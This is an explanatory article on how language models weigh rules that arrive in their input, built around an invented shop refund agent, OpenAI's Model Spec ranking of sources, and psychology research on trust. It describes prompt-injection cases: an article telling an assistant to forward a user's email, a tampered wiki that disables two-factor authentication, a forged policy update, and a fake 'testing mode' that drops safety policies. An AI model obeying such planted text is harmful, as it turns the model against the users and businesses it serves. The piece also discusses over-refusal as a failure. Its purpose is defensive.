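# Epistemic vigilance in language models: judging the principles that arrive in context

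## What in-context principles are and why a model must judge them

Epistemic vigilance is the capacity to judge both the source and the content of a message before accepting it. The term comes from research on how people guard against misinformation, and AI researchers have since applied it to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models act on text from the company that trained them, the business that deploys them, the user, and any web pages and files they read during a task. Some of that text should change what a model does, some is sound but irrelevant, and some comes from people who want to turn the model against the business or user it serves.

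### One stream of text

A language model receives a company's rules, a customer's question and the contents of a web page as one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it computes what should come next. Developers divide this sequence into messages and label each with a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds an application on the model, and user messages from the person using that application. Assistant messages hold the model's own replies, and tool messages hold the output of programs the model has called, such as a web search or a database lookup.

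The application sets these role labels, and they are coarse. OpenAI describes the user role as also a catch-all for data an application wants to pass in, so a customer's own sentence and a file the customer found online can have the same label. Developers may also insert "assistant" messages that the model never produced. A role is therefore evidence of a text's provenance (its true origin) but doesn't prove it.

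After its first training, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a list of orders by writing more orders. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on conversations in which the assistant does what the messages ask. This makes the model useful, but it also makes it responsive to rules in general, because the training rewards acting on text that has the form of an instruction. If nearly every instruction in the examples comes from someone entitled to give it, the model has few chances to learn that the source of an instruction matters too. A well-built database keeps its commands apart from whatever a customer types into a web form, but a language model processes a rule in a customer's attachment through the same computation as a rule from the developer. It can tell them apart only by using what it has learned about roles and content.

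An in-context principle is a general rule of conduct or reasoning that a model gets from its input rather than its training. "Offer refunds for 30 days" is a rule of conduct, and "In these records the day comes before the month" is a rule for interpreting dates. A request for a birthday poem isn't a principle, because it only asks for a single thing.

Developers depend on such principles because training cannot supply everything a model needs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training process covers every situation that arises in real use, and that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full circumstances. For example, a shop that changes its refund terms can't wait for a new model, so it writes the new terms into the developer's message and expects the model to follow them the same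 day.

The same openness makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The people and organisations with that authority are the model's principals. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. A line at the end of the article orders the assistant to search the user's email for sensitive data and forward it to a stranger. The user is a principal but has probably never read that line. OpenAI recommends that the assistant draft the summary, mention the odd instruction and ask whether the user meant it.

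### Four messages to a support agent

Consider an invented British shop that uses a language model to handle customer support. The developer's policy allows refunds within 30 days of the order. The agent may pay refunds of up to 200 pounds itself, and anything above that goes to a human colleague. On 20 April a customer asks for a refund on a coffee machine that cost 240 pounds. The order record shows a debit-card purchase on 18/03 and a delivery on 03/04. While handling the case, the agent meets four messages:

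- The developer amends the policy: the 30 days now run from delivery instead of from the order.
- The agent has told the customer that the machine arrived on 4 March, too long ago for a refund. The customer replies that the shop writes the day first, so the machine arrived on 3 April.
- A note in the agent's memory, which the developer put there last year, contains a rule for gift cards: when a customer has paid with one, the money goes back onto that card.
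- A document that the customer attaches, with the heading of a policy update, contains an announcement that the shop has lifted the 200-pound limit and that the agent may now pay any refund itself.

To handle in-context principles well, the agent has to judge whether each one's source may give orders, whether its content is true or sound, and whether it applies to the case at hand. Any combination of answers is possible.

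| Message | May the source set refund policy? | Is the content true or sound? | Does it apply to this refund? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's amendment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's correction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stored gift-card note | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attached document | No | No, the limit still stands | It would, if genuine |

The developer's amendment and the customer's correction both deserve acceptance, for quite different reasons. A shop's refund period is whatever the shop decides, so here the developer's word is enough, and the agent needs no argument for counting from delivery. The amendment simply replaces the older rule. OpenAI has a similar provision, under which a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal rank. (A ranking of roles settles conflicts between unequal ones.)

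The date the coffee machine was delivered, on the other hand, doesn't depend on anyone's standing, so the agent has to check the record. The record supports the customer. The order date, 18/03, only makes sense with the day first, and if the delivery date, 03/04, meant 4 March, the machine would have arrived two weeks before the customer ordered it. The customer has supplied a corrective principle, an in-context principle that would repair a real error in what the model does or believes. The agent should adopt it, and would have the same reason to adopt it from a passer-by, but being right about the date doesn't give the customer any authority over the refund limit.

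A source with full authority can also be wrong. A developer may leave out a "not", for example. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a model may set aside an instruction it suspects is a mistake, and should seek confirmation before acting on such an instruction if the action could have bad consequences. Authority can also pass to a source that no longer deserves it. In another of OpenAI's cases, a user tells the assistant to carry out the security instructions on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has tampered with the page, which now includes directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Although the user did delegate authority to that page, the assistant in the recommended reply questions the instructions, because they are the opposite of what an IT department would normally want, and waits for the user to confirm.

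The gift-card note has a sound source and accurate content, but it applies only to payments by gift card, and this customer paid another way. An agent that applied it anyway would try to send 240 pounds to a card the customer never used. Errors like this are easy to overlook because they involve no attacker and no falsehood, and they become more likely as models carry more notes from one conversation to the next. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, partly to address memory. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), on the German trade site KIberblick, the new version requires models not to use remembered context merely because they have it, and to weigh its benefit against the risk that it is stale or misread. A request that a user makes once, in one setting, should not become a standing preference unless the user wants that. A preference that the model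 has inferred may not override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.

OpenAI's 2025 text uses "applicable" more broadly than the table above, so that an instruction also stops being applicable when it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. For the shop, it is better to keep the two meanings separate, because no other rule overrides the gift-card note, and it will be the right rule tomorrow when somebody returns a kettle bought with a gift card.

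The attached document removes the one obstacle between the customer and an immediate payment. This doesn't make it more credible, because anyone forging a policy update would write one that did the same. Even if the shop really had lifted the limit that morning and the customer had obtained a genuine copy of the announcement, the agent would do well to wait for the developer, because it cannot tell a real copy from a forged one and a file in a customer's hands does not change the policy. The agent can treat the file as information and pass it on without accusing the customer, who may have found it on a discount forum and believed it.

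### Why obeying everything and refusing everything both fail

An agent that obeys every rule it reads will pay out the 240 pounds based on the attachment. Anyone who can give it text can change its policy, so a customer can override the developer's limit by submitting a document that contradicts it.

The opposite agent accepts nothing that arrives after its original policy. It keeps counting from 18 March, so by its count the refund period ended on 17 April. When the customer disputes its reading of the delivery date, it stands by 4 March. The customer gets no refund, although the amended policy allows until 3 May. This agent never breaches the refund limit, so a shop that checked only for unauthorised payments would think it excellent. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correction or Manipulation?* that existing evaluations have the same problem. If a test records only how often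 pressure succeeds, an agent that resists everything looks the same as one that resists only what it should. A related fault is over-refusal, which means rejecting harmless or legitimate requests because they resemble forbidden ones. An agent that distrusted all attachments would reject a customer's real receipt.

Cruder rules of thumb do somewhat better but still go wrong. If the agent listens only to the developer, it gets the refund period right and ignores the attachment, but it never learns that it misread the date. If it accepts whatever seems plausible, it accepts the customer's correction and quite possibly the attachment too, since shops do change their limits and a forged notice can look as ordinary as a real one.

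This is why the definition of epistemic vigilance includes both source and content. Basta and colleagues, who take the concept from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and co-authors, stress that a vigilant listener accepts claims that survive scrutiny, which makes vigilance different from distrust. Their experiment with a customer support agent shows why neither trusting nor distrusting every customer would work. The agent's policy permits account changes only for customers whose identity the system has verified, and a system message reports whether verification succeeded. Simulated customers apply the same pressure in either case. A customer who insists on changing an email address is right if verification succeeded and wrong if it failed, and the agent can tell which only from the system message.

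The developer's amendment also involves corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, modified or shut down by those entitled to do so. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October revision leaves the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged but adds a section on corrigibility, which requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown and to flag its disagreements. In the shop, an agent that finds the new refund period too generous can tell the developer so, but must then apply it. The agent doesn't owe the customer the same deference, because the customer is correcting its reading of a date and isn't entitled to change the agent itself. How far a corrigible model may scrutinise its overseers is disputed. An agent that weighed the wisdom of every amendment before complying would be hard to correct, even if it reasoned carefully.

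OpenAI has been asking for more judgement of this sort. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October revision, describes models that handle situations their instructions don't address well, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Good judgement will often mean asking. One example from the revised spec, as KIberblick retells it, is an agent that pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user first when a payee's bank details have changed. Similarly, the support agent can count the 30 days from 3 April, tell the customer that the request is in time, and send the 240-pound refund to its human colleague with the document attached. The colleague can quickly find out from the developer whether anyone has changed the limit.

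## How people judge what they are told

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues drew on philosophy, linguistics and psychology to argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. They called several of their assumptions speculative, but psychologists have since tested parts of the account and expressed one part mathematically.

### Why communication needs both trust and checking

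A listener normally wants to learn something true and relevant, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and telling the truth is only one way to do that. Their interests often overlap but rarely coincide exactly, so a speaker will sometimes do better by misleading. Sperber and colleagues consider deception a bigger problem than honest error. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so if everyone were honest, we would do well to believe them almost blindly.

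If listeners believed everything, speakers could profit from lying whenever their interests diverged from the listener's. Statements would become less reliable, and eventually listeners would do better to stop listening. If listeners believed nothing, speakers would have no reason to speak. Since people talk constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to gain on average. They compare this to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also track each other's paths, mostly without noticing, and take more care when someone walks erratically.

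A good source has to be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both depend on the topic and the situation. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging people this finely takes effort, and listeners often rely on general impressions instead. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, trustworthiness ratings of faces seen for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Such impressions may be quite wrong, and people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds. Yet even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

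Some messages deserve belief or disbelief no matter who sends them. A valid proof is still valid when a known liar presents it, and anyone who says "I am mute" aloud is saying something false. More often, listeners compare a message with what they already believe, which Sperber and colleagues call coherence checking. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you must give up either your belief about Gil's job or some of your trust in Lucy. If Lucy is unreliable, you can ignore her. If she knows Gil well and you were only guessing, you correct your belief. If you were confident in both your belief and Lucy, you have to work out which is less secure. Source and content are therefore hard to judge separately, because a surprising message is a reason to trust its source less, but if the source is good, it is also a reason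 to doubt the old belief.

Nobody can compare each message with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners check a message against the few beliefs that already came to mind while they worked out what the speaker meant. This check takes little effort but is incomplete, and a speaker who is doubted can bring up further facts. In another example, Barbara thinks that Steve has a new girlfriend. Andy doubts it, so Barbara mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy may now accept the conclusion because the facts support it, whatever he thinks of Barbara's judgement. The support agent accepted the customer's reading of the delivery date in much the same way, because the order record supported it.

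Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, two of the paper's co-authors, go further and argue that reasoning exists mainly for such exchanges. On their view, people reason to find arguments that will convince vigilant listeners and to evaluate the arguments others offer. This would explain why people persistently look for reasons that support their own side. The habit does little harm when others disagree and can point out the weaknesses, but when everyone in a group agrees, it can make the group more extreme.

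### Remembering where something came from

A listener who has judged a source well still has to remember later which source it was. Psychologists call this source monitoring. The standard account is *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), which Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell summarise in an encyclopedia entry of the same name. People infer from a memory's features whether they saw an event, heard about it or dreamt it, because the memory does not usually include a label recording its origin. Memories of real events tend to have more detail about sights, places and times, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining them. The two kinds overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

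Most of these inferences are quick. When a mistake would have serious consequences, people check more deliberately. Someone with a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party may recall that Frank was out of town that week and conclude that the memory must be wrong.

Source confusion means attributing a memory to the wrong origin. In experiments that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people who heard a list of words such as "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" later remembered hearing "needle". Others heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher and remembered hearing that he had broken it. Both groups had probably mistaken their own thoughts for something they were told. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017) write in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* that accurate and inaccurate attributions arise in the same way. In one brain-imaging study they review, activity that matched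 the content of the wrong source predicted when participants would make an error.

When people can't remember enough detail to identify a source, they may also choose the most plausible one. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This works as long as sources behave as expected. It would also help a forger, who only has to write what the supposed source might plausibly have written.

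Forgetting a source can also revive a message that the listener had rightly discounted. In the sleeper effect, someone encounters a persuasive message along with a reason to doubt it, such as a warning label. The warning lowers belief at first, but over time the person stops connecting it with the message, and the message regains its influence. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies this to warnings on fake news, which helped only briefly before bias returned. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* notes a related result from research on eyewitness memory, where warnings reduce the effects of misinformation but rarely eliminate them.

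A source's apparent credibility makes a moderate difference at first. A meta-analysis reported in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* found an effect on attitudes of 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations when measured directly after the message, and found that the effect depends on the delay. Some of it may disappear within an hour. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes an experiment with 45 minutes of unrelated tasks between reading and testing. The researchers expected this delay to remove the influence of credibility for participants who learned about the source only after forming a picture of the events. Participants who knew about the source beforehand should have built that knowledge into their picture. If so, a label about the source's credibility is more useful before a text than after it.

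### The dispute over gullibility

Some psychologists think that checking always comes second, after a moment of belief. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested two old views. Descartes held that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza held that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert and his colleagues compare Spinoza's view to a library that labels only fiction, so that a new novel passes for fact until somebody has read and labelled it. Both views predict the same beliefs when people have time to finish, but Spinoza's predicts that people who are interrupted will be left believing falsehoods.

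In the first experiment, 35 students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly defined Hopi words. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. The students later took a test on each statement.

| Result in the later test | No interruption | Interruption |
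| --- | --- | --- |
| True statements correctly identified | 55% | 58% |
| False statements correctly identified | 55% | 35% |
| False statements remembered as true | 21% | 33% |
| True statements remembered as false | 22% | 17% |

A second experiment used video of smiling men. Twenty students learned, either before or after seeing each face, whether the man's happiness was genuine. Interruption lowered their later recognition of false smiles from 65% to 35%, but had no significant effect on their recognition of genuine ones. It impaired recognition of false smiles even when students knew in advance that the smiles were false.

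*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) extended the finding to decisions. As the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* describes, participants read crime reports in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false. Some false statements made the crime seem worse, and others milder. Participants who also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers tended to believe the false statements and let them influence the prison terms they recommended.

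The first two experiments were small. In the language experiment, each student saw only two false statements with an interruption. Correct answers for those statements fell by 20 percentage points, but answers of "true" rose by only 12, so some students had lost track of whether a statement was true or false without coming to believe it.

Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had a reason to care about the statements. Nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, so working out whether to believe it would be wasted effort. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran otherwise similar experiments with statements that are informative when false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and no longer found automatic acceptance. Their result is good evidence against the claim that understanding always brings belief. It is a weaker reply to the sentencing experiments, because the false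 details there were obviously relevant to the sentence. I think both sets of results would fit if rejecting a message takes some effort, which people make when the message matters and they have attention to spare.

Sperber and colleagues also think that the gullibility view confuses understanding with believing. Suppose Andy objects that champagne is too expensive for Joan to bring to a party, and Barbara answers that Joan "has money". To understand her, Andy has to work out that her answer, if it were true, would be relevant because it would mean Joan can easily afford champagne. He can do this and still think that Barbara is wrong. They add that someone who trusted by default and became critical only when circumstances called for it would already need to be vigilant to notice those circumstances.

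In a 2017 review, Mercier extended the argument beyond the laboratory, concluding that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising change far fewer minds than people suppose, and that the false beliefs that do spread tend to fit what their audience already believed. This makes people seem less gullible, but it also means that coherence checking does little to stop a falsehood that agrees with existing beliefs.

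The philosopher Kourken Michaelian accepts that most of what people tell each other is reliable, but thinks the honesty of speakers explains this much better than the vigilance of listeners. If listeners can hardly tell lies from truths, their checking cannot be what filters out the lies. Sperber and colleagues agree that people are bad at detecting lies from behaviour, but hold that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant, since vigilance reduces the number of situations in which lying benefits the speaker. On this view, checking can be valuable even if it rarely catches anyone. Lie-detection experiments can't settle the disagreement, because they test how well listeners judge a speaker's manner, not what speakers would do if listeners stopped checking.

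### Discounting advice from people with something to gain

A speaker's motives matter in all of this, but Sperber and colleagues gave no exact account of how a listener should allow for them. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, supplied one. They assume that a speaker who gives advice cares to some degree about the listener and to some degree about herself:

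speaker's overall reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's own reward)

Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence. At 1 she considers only the listener's good, and at 0 only her own. The speaker tends to choose the words that will bring her the highest overall reward, given what a naive listener would do on hearing them. The more exactly she does this, the larger a second number, β (beta):

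probability of giving the advice ∝ exp(β × expected overall reward)

A vigilant listener uses Bayes' rule to judge whether advice is good for him. He considers how likely the speaker would have been to give that advice if it were good for him, and how likely if it weren't.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. A friend can either recommend a credit card or say nothing, and you would follow her advice. The card has an even chance of being better for you than your current one. A good card is worth 1 to you, a poor one is worth 0, silence is worth 0 to both of you, and β is 4. If she cares equally about both of you (λ = 0.5) and receives no bonus, she recommends a good card 88% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, so her recommendation should raise your confidence in the card from 50% to 64%. If she receives a bonus worth 1 for recommending it, those rates rise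 to 98% and 88%, and her recommendation should raise your confidence only to 53%, because the bonus largely explains it. If she cares mostly about you (λ = 0.9), the bonus makes less difference, and your confidence should be 66% without it and 62% with it.

Oktar and colleagues first tested this on 77 people, who imagined getting such a recommendation from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner. They drew stronger conclusions from people they considered more altruistic, and advice from a stranger could push their opinion of the card below neutral.

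*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* tested a later version of the model on a larger scale. In its first experiment, 626 participants each judged advice about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. For the card, the adviser received no bonus, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger incentives reduced belief in the advice, and benevolence weakened this effect, as the model predicts. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, the model's average predictions correlated with participants' average answers at 0.94 or higher in all three settings. However, a much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from her benevolence, fitted the individual answers slightly better, so at this point there was little reason to think that people do anything as sophisticated as the Bayesian calculation.

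The second experiment, with 555 participants, separated the two more clearly. The researchers changed the situations so that the adviser gained when the listener gained, for example by splitting the referral bonus equally. Participants now trusted the advice more as the incentive grew. The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with their average answers in each setting, while the subtraction rule's predictions correlated negatively, from −0.21 to −0.59.

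People may still use simple rules and switch between them. The researchers acknowledge that a rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would have done well in the second experiment. They also explained the shared interest to participants and excluded 83 who failed to understand it. The experiments are good evidence that people use information about motives sensibly when they have it, but they don't show how well people work out a stranger's motives for themselves.

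### What carries over to a designed system

The most useful idea for a language model may be that one can understand a message without accepting it. An assistant can read the customer's attached "policy update" and report its instructions without changing the refund limit. The incentive model also applies to language models, provided that designers copy all of it. The customer gains from both the attached document and the correction about the delivery date, but the correction is right. An agent that discounted everything said by people who stood to gain would reject both. Researchers have begun to test whether models use evidence about motives as the incentive model describes.

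A designer can also give a system a record of origin that stays attached to the text, which human memory lacks. Role labels are a first attempt, though models do confuse roles. The record has to survive any later changes to the text. If an agent summarises a suspicious web page in its own notes without recording the source, it may later treat the page's claims as its own knowledge, much as people do in the sleeper effect.

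Language models also lack other protections that people have. People who lie to their acquaintances risk their reputation, and Sperber and colleagues argue that this makes honesty worthwhile in the long run. Someone attacking a language model can often open a new conversation, where the model doesn't remember the last attempt, and try again with little effort or risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An error rate that would be excellent for a person dealing with neighbours may therefore be far too high for a model. Michaelian attributes the reliability of testimony to the honesty of speakers, which can't be assumed of people who plant instructions in web pages.

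The model often has no record of a speaker's past conduct, and general reputation is an imperfect substitute. Sperber and colleagues point out that many reputations spread only because everyone repeats them, and that agreement among several people is good evidence only if they reached their opinions independently. Ten web pages that had copied a rule from one another would therefore not be good evidence for it. Human societies partly deal with this through institutions that certify doctors or accountants. Similarly, a shop could send its agent genuine policy changes only through a channel that customers can't write to.

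Coherence checking needs the most adaptation because it was an account of how people assess factual claims, and a principle is often a norm. "The 30 days run from delivery" is neither true nor false until the shop adopts it. The forged announcement that the shop has lifted its 200-pound limit makes a factual claim, but it is consistent with everything the agent knows about the coffee machine. Sperber and colleagues observe that someone who makes an assertion claims to know something, while someone who makes a request claims the practical or moral authority to expect compliance. So the agent has to consider the sender's authority and whether the new rule fits its other rules and the purposes they serve. A rule that gave refunds to whichever customers complained most would contradict no fact about any order, but it would defeat the purpose of a refund policy. The agent also cannot reject every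 rule that conflicts with its existing ones, because a genuine amendment always conflicts with the rule it replaces.

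## Deciding which sources may issue principles

A support agent can't identify a forged change to the refund policy by checking whether it conflicts with the old rule, because a genuine change would conflict too. The builder first has to settle who may change the policy, because the agent can't check a message properly without knowing what its sender is entitled to decide.

In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says its models should follow a ranking of sources, the chain of command, rather than whichever instructions they think will do the most good. They should do so even when some people would dislike the result in a particular case. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to choose between instructions by the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions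 for everyone who uses them.

### The levels of authority

OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, and an instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in the conversation |
| System | The Model Spec and OpenAI's system messages | Root |
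| Developer | Developer messages and some defaults in the Model Spec | Root and system; developers can change the defaults |
| User | User messages and some defaults in the Model Spec | Any level above; users can also change the defaults |
| Guideline | Further defaults in the Model Spec, such as those on style | Any level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages, quoted or untrusted text, images | These cannot issue instructions unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

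Even OpenAI's system messages can't override root-level rules. In one example, a system message announces a special testing mode and tells the model to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse to write prohibited content. The system level is for rules that vary, for instance with the product or the user's age. Developers outrank users because OpenAI wants to give developers broad latitude and trusts that those who restrict their customers too much will lose them to competitors.

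Defaults apply until someone changes them, either implicitly or explicitly. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness is a user-level default, which only an explicit instruction can change, so that it doesn't change with the tone of a conversation. The assistant's own earlier messages rank lowest, so a model can't give itself an exception by mentioning one in an earlier reply.

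OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that mostly concerned other matters, such as how models should treat teenagers. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the Model Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions, but OpenAI has moved a few rules between levels. For example, the rule on controlling side effects is now at user level instead of root level, so a user can explicitly override it. OpenAI also now lists manipulation by third parties among the main risks. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

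### From messages to applicable instructions

To find out which instructions apply, the model first collects all the instructions in the Model Spec and all those in unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each takes the authority level of the section or message that contains it. The model then discards any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake.

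An instruction can conflict with what a higher source evidently meant, even if it does not contradict that source's words. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a recipe assistant for the latest sports news. The developer may never have mentioned sport, but the request goes against the purpose of the application, so the assistant politely offers cooking tips instead. The model must also judge whether a new instruction replaces an earlier one, because the user may have changed the subject or may be asking a follow-up question. When in doubt, the model should assume that the earlier context still matters.

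Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs supply no candidate principles unless an applicable instruction from a higher level delegates authority to them. The shop's developer might tell the agent to follow the refund terms in a particular file, which would then count as instructions. A builder should limit such a grant to a stated subject, so that a file of refund terms can't also change who receives customer data. Nobody should be able to delegate more authority than they have. If the customer writes "please follow the attached policy", the attachment gains at most a user's authority, and the developer's 200-pound limit still overrides it.

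Limits are also needed when a model delegates to sub-agents. OpenAI requires any sub-agent to work within the same agreed scope as the model that called it, including spending limits and a time when work must stop. Only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to pay 240 pounds could ask another agent to pay it.

### Arguments about what a rule means

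A ranking that only blocked open contradiction would be easy to get around. A customer could accept the 200-pound limit but argue that it doesn't cover coffee machines. OpenAI therefore tells its models not to let lower-level text influence how they interpret higher-level principles. The ban covers commands to ignore the rules, warnings that people will die if the model refuses, and logical arguments that the rules already permit the request. It also covers the model's own previous messages. The model should generally decline to debate the point.

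The drawback is that some of those arguments will be good. Suppose the customer points out that the limit exists to prevent fraud and that nothing about this order is suspicious. That may well be true, and a human manager might make an exception. But if the agent accepted such reasoning, the limit would stop only people who argue badly. The agent can instead pass the argument to its human colleague, who can find out whether the developer agrees.

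The ban is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's instruction to consider context when interpreting a rule, since most of the context comes from the user. One workable approach is to let users supply the facts to which a rule applies but not redefine its terms. If the customer corrects the delivery date, "30 days from delivery" keeps its meaning. If the customer argued that a machine counts as delivered only after its first use, the agent should leave that question to the shop.

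### The ranking as a procedure

OpenAI describes its ranking in words, but its core fits into a short formal rule. Let F₀ be the set of all responses the model could give. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the sets of responses that satisfy each constraint, starting with constraints from the highest level and, within a level, with the newest. Then for each constraint in turn:

Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets

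Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model keeps a new constraint only if some response can satisfy it along with every constraint already kept. It then chooses the most useful of the remaining responses. A lower-level constraint can't displace a higher one, but the model drops the lower one only when the two can't be combined, so a customer who asks for short answers in Welsh gets them. The model has to treat each demand in a message as a separate constraint. Otherwise, one forbidden demand would make it drop the legitimate ones too.

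Root-level principles rarely rule out every response, because most of them are prohibitions, and a model can usually comply with all the prohibitions by doing nothing. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict.

For the coffee machine, no root or system rule affects the refund, so the agent starts with the developer:

1. The amended policy counts 30 days from delivery. The machine arrived on 3 April, so the agent must treat the request of 20 April as in time. It keeps this constraint.
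2. Refunds above 200 pounds go to a human colleague. The agent can accept the request as in time and still refer it, so it keeps this one too.
3. The old policy counts 30 days from the order, which would make the request three days late. No response can satisfy both this and the amendment, so the agent drops the old rule.
4. Refunds on gift-card purchases go back onto the card. This customer used a debit card, so every response satisfies the rule. The agent can keep it without any effect on the result.
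5. The customer wants a refund. Referring the case is compatible with that. If the customer also demanded that the agent pay immediately, it would drop that demand alone.

The attached "policy update" supplies no constraint. A sensible employee would also conclude that the request is in time and that a colleague should approve the 240 pounds. The fourth step assumes that the application presents the stored note as a developer instruction. If the note arrives as the output of a memory tool, it has no authority unless the developer delegates some to that memory. The step also depends on the words "when a customer has paid with one", because a note shortened to "refund to gift card" would rule out the correct response.

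### Why rank settles commands and evidence settles claims

The outcome also depends on the customer's correction of the delivery date, which isn't among those five steps because it isn't an instruction. If the agent had still believed that the machine arrived on 4 March, it would have calculated that the amended refund period ended on 3 April and turned down a valid request, despite applying every rule in the right order.

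Whether a command takes effect depends on the authority of the person giving it. A customer with excellent evidence that a 60-day refund period would be better for business has not changed the policy, and if an agent followed whichever commands had the best evidence and arguments behind them, the most persuasive customer would set it. Facts don't depend on authority, so an agent that used authority to decide what is true would inherit all its developer's errors, and customers would have no way to correct them.

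The forged announcement is harder to classify because it is a claim about a command. Whether the shop has lifted its limit is a factual question that the developer can answer. If the shop has given the command, its effect depends on the shop's rank.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as outside content that attempts to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine, whether or not the content looks like an instruction. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and names the marketplace's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence for a refund of $1,074.99 is an injection, because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false story about damage would be misinformation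 instead, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer. Detecting the false story would ordinarily take independent evidence.

Taken alone, that definition would count the customer who corrects the delivery date as an attacker, since customers don't determine who qualifies for a refund. The benchmark's fuller conditions avoid this by requiring the attacker's intended outcome to be inconsistent with the user's request, or with the record or procedure that the request designates. The customer's correction agrees with the order record, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

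Zhang and colleagues also tie a source's authority to a particular decision, which a single ranking of roles cannot do. An order record and a buyer's complaint may both reach the agent as tool output. The agent should not take instructions from either, but it should rely on the record for the price and on the complaint for what the buyer is unhappy about. The shop's builder therefore needs both the ranking and a list of which source settles each question. The developer decides the refund terms and the limit, the order record establishes what the customer paid and when the machine arrived, and the customer decides whether to ask for a refund.

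### Mistaken rules and rival principals

If the developer types "3 days" instead of "30", the formal procedure will keep the error and reject nearly everybody. OpenAI's filter for suspected mistakes is meant to catch such cases, but it gives the model some discretion over its own rules, and an attacker can try to make a sound rule look mistaken. An agent that suspects a mistake should ask the developer and take the more cautious option until the developer answers. If the rule restricts the agent's powers, the agent should keep following it, because wrongly ignoring a spending limit can lose the shop money that it won't recover. If the rule expands the agent's powers, the agent should wait for confirmation before using the new ones.

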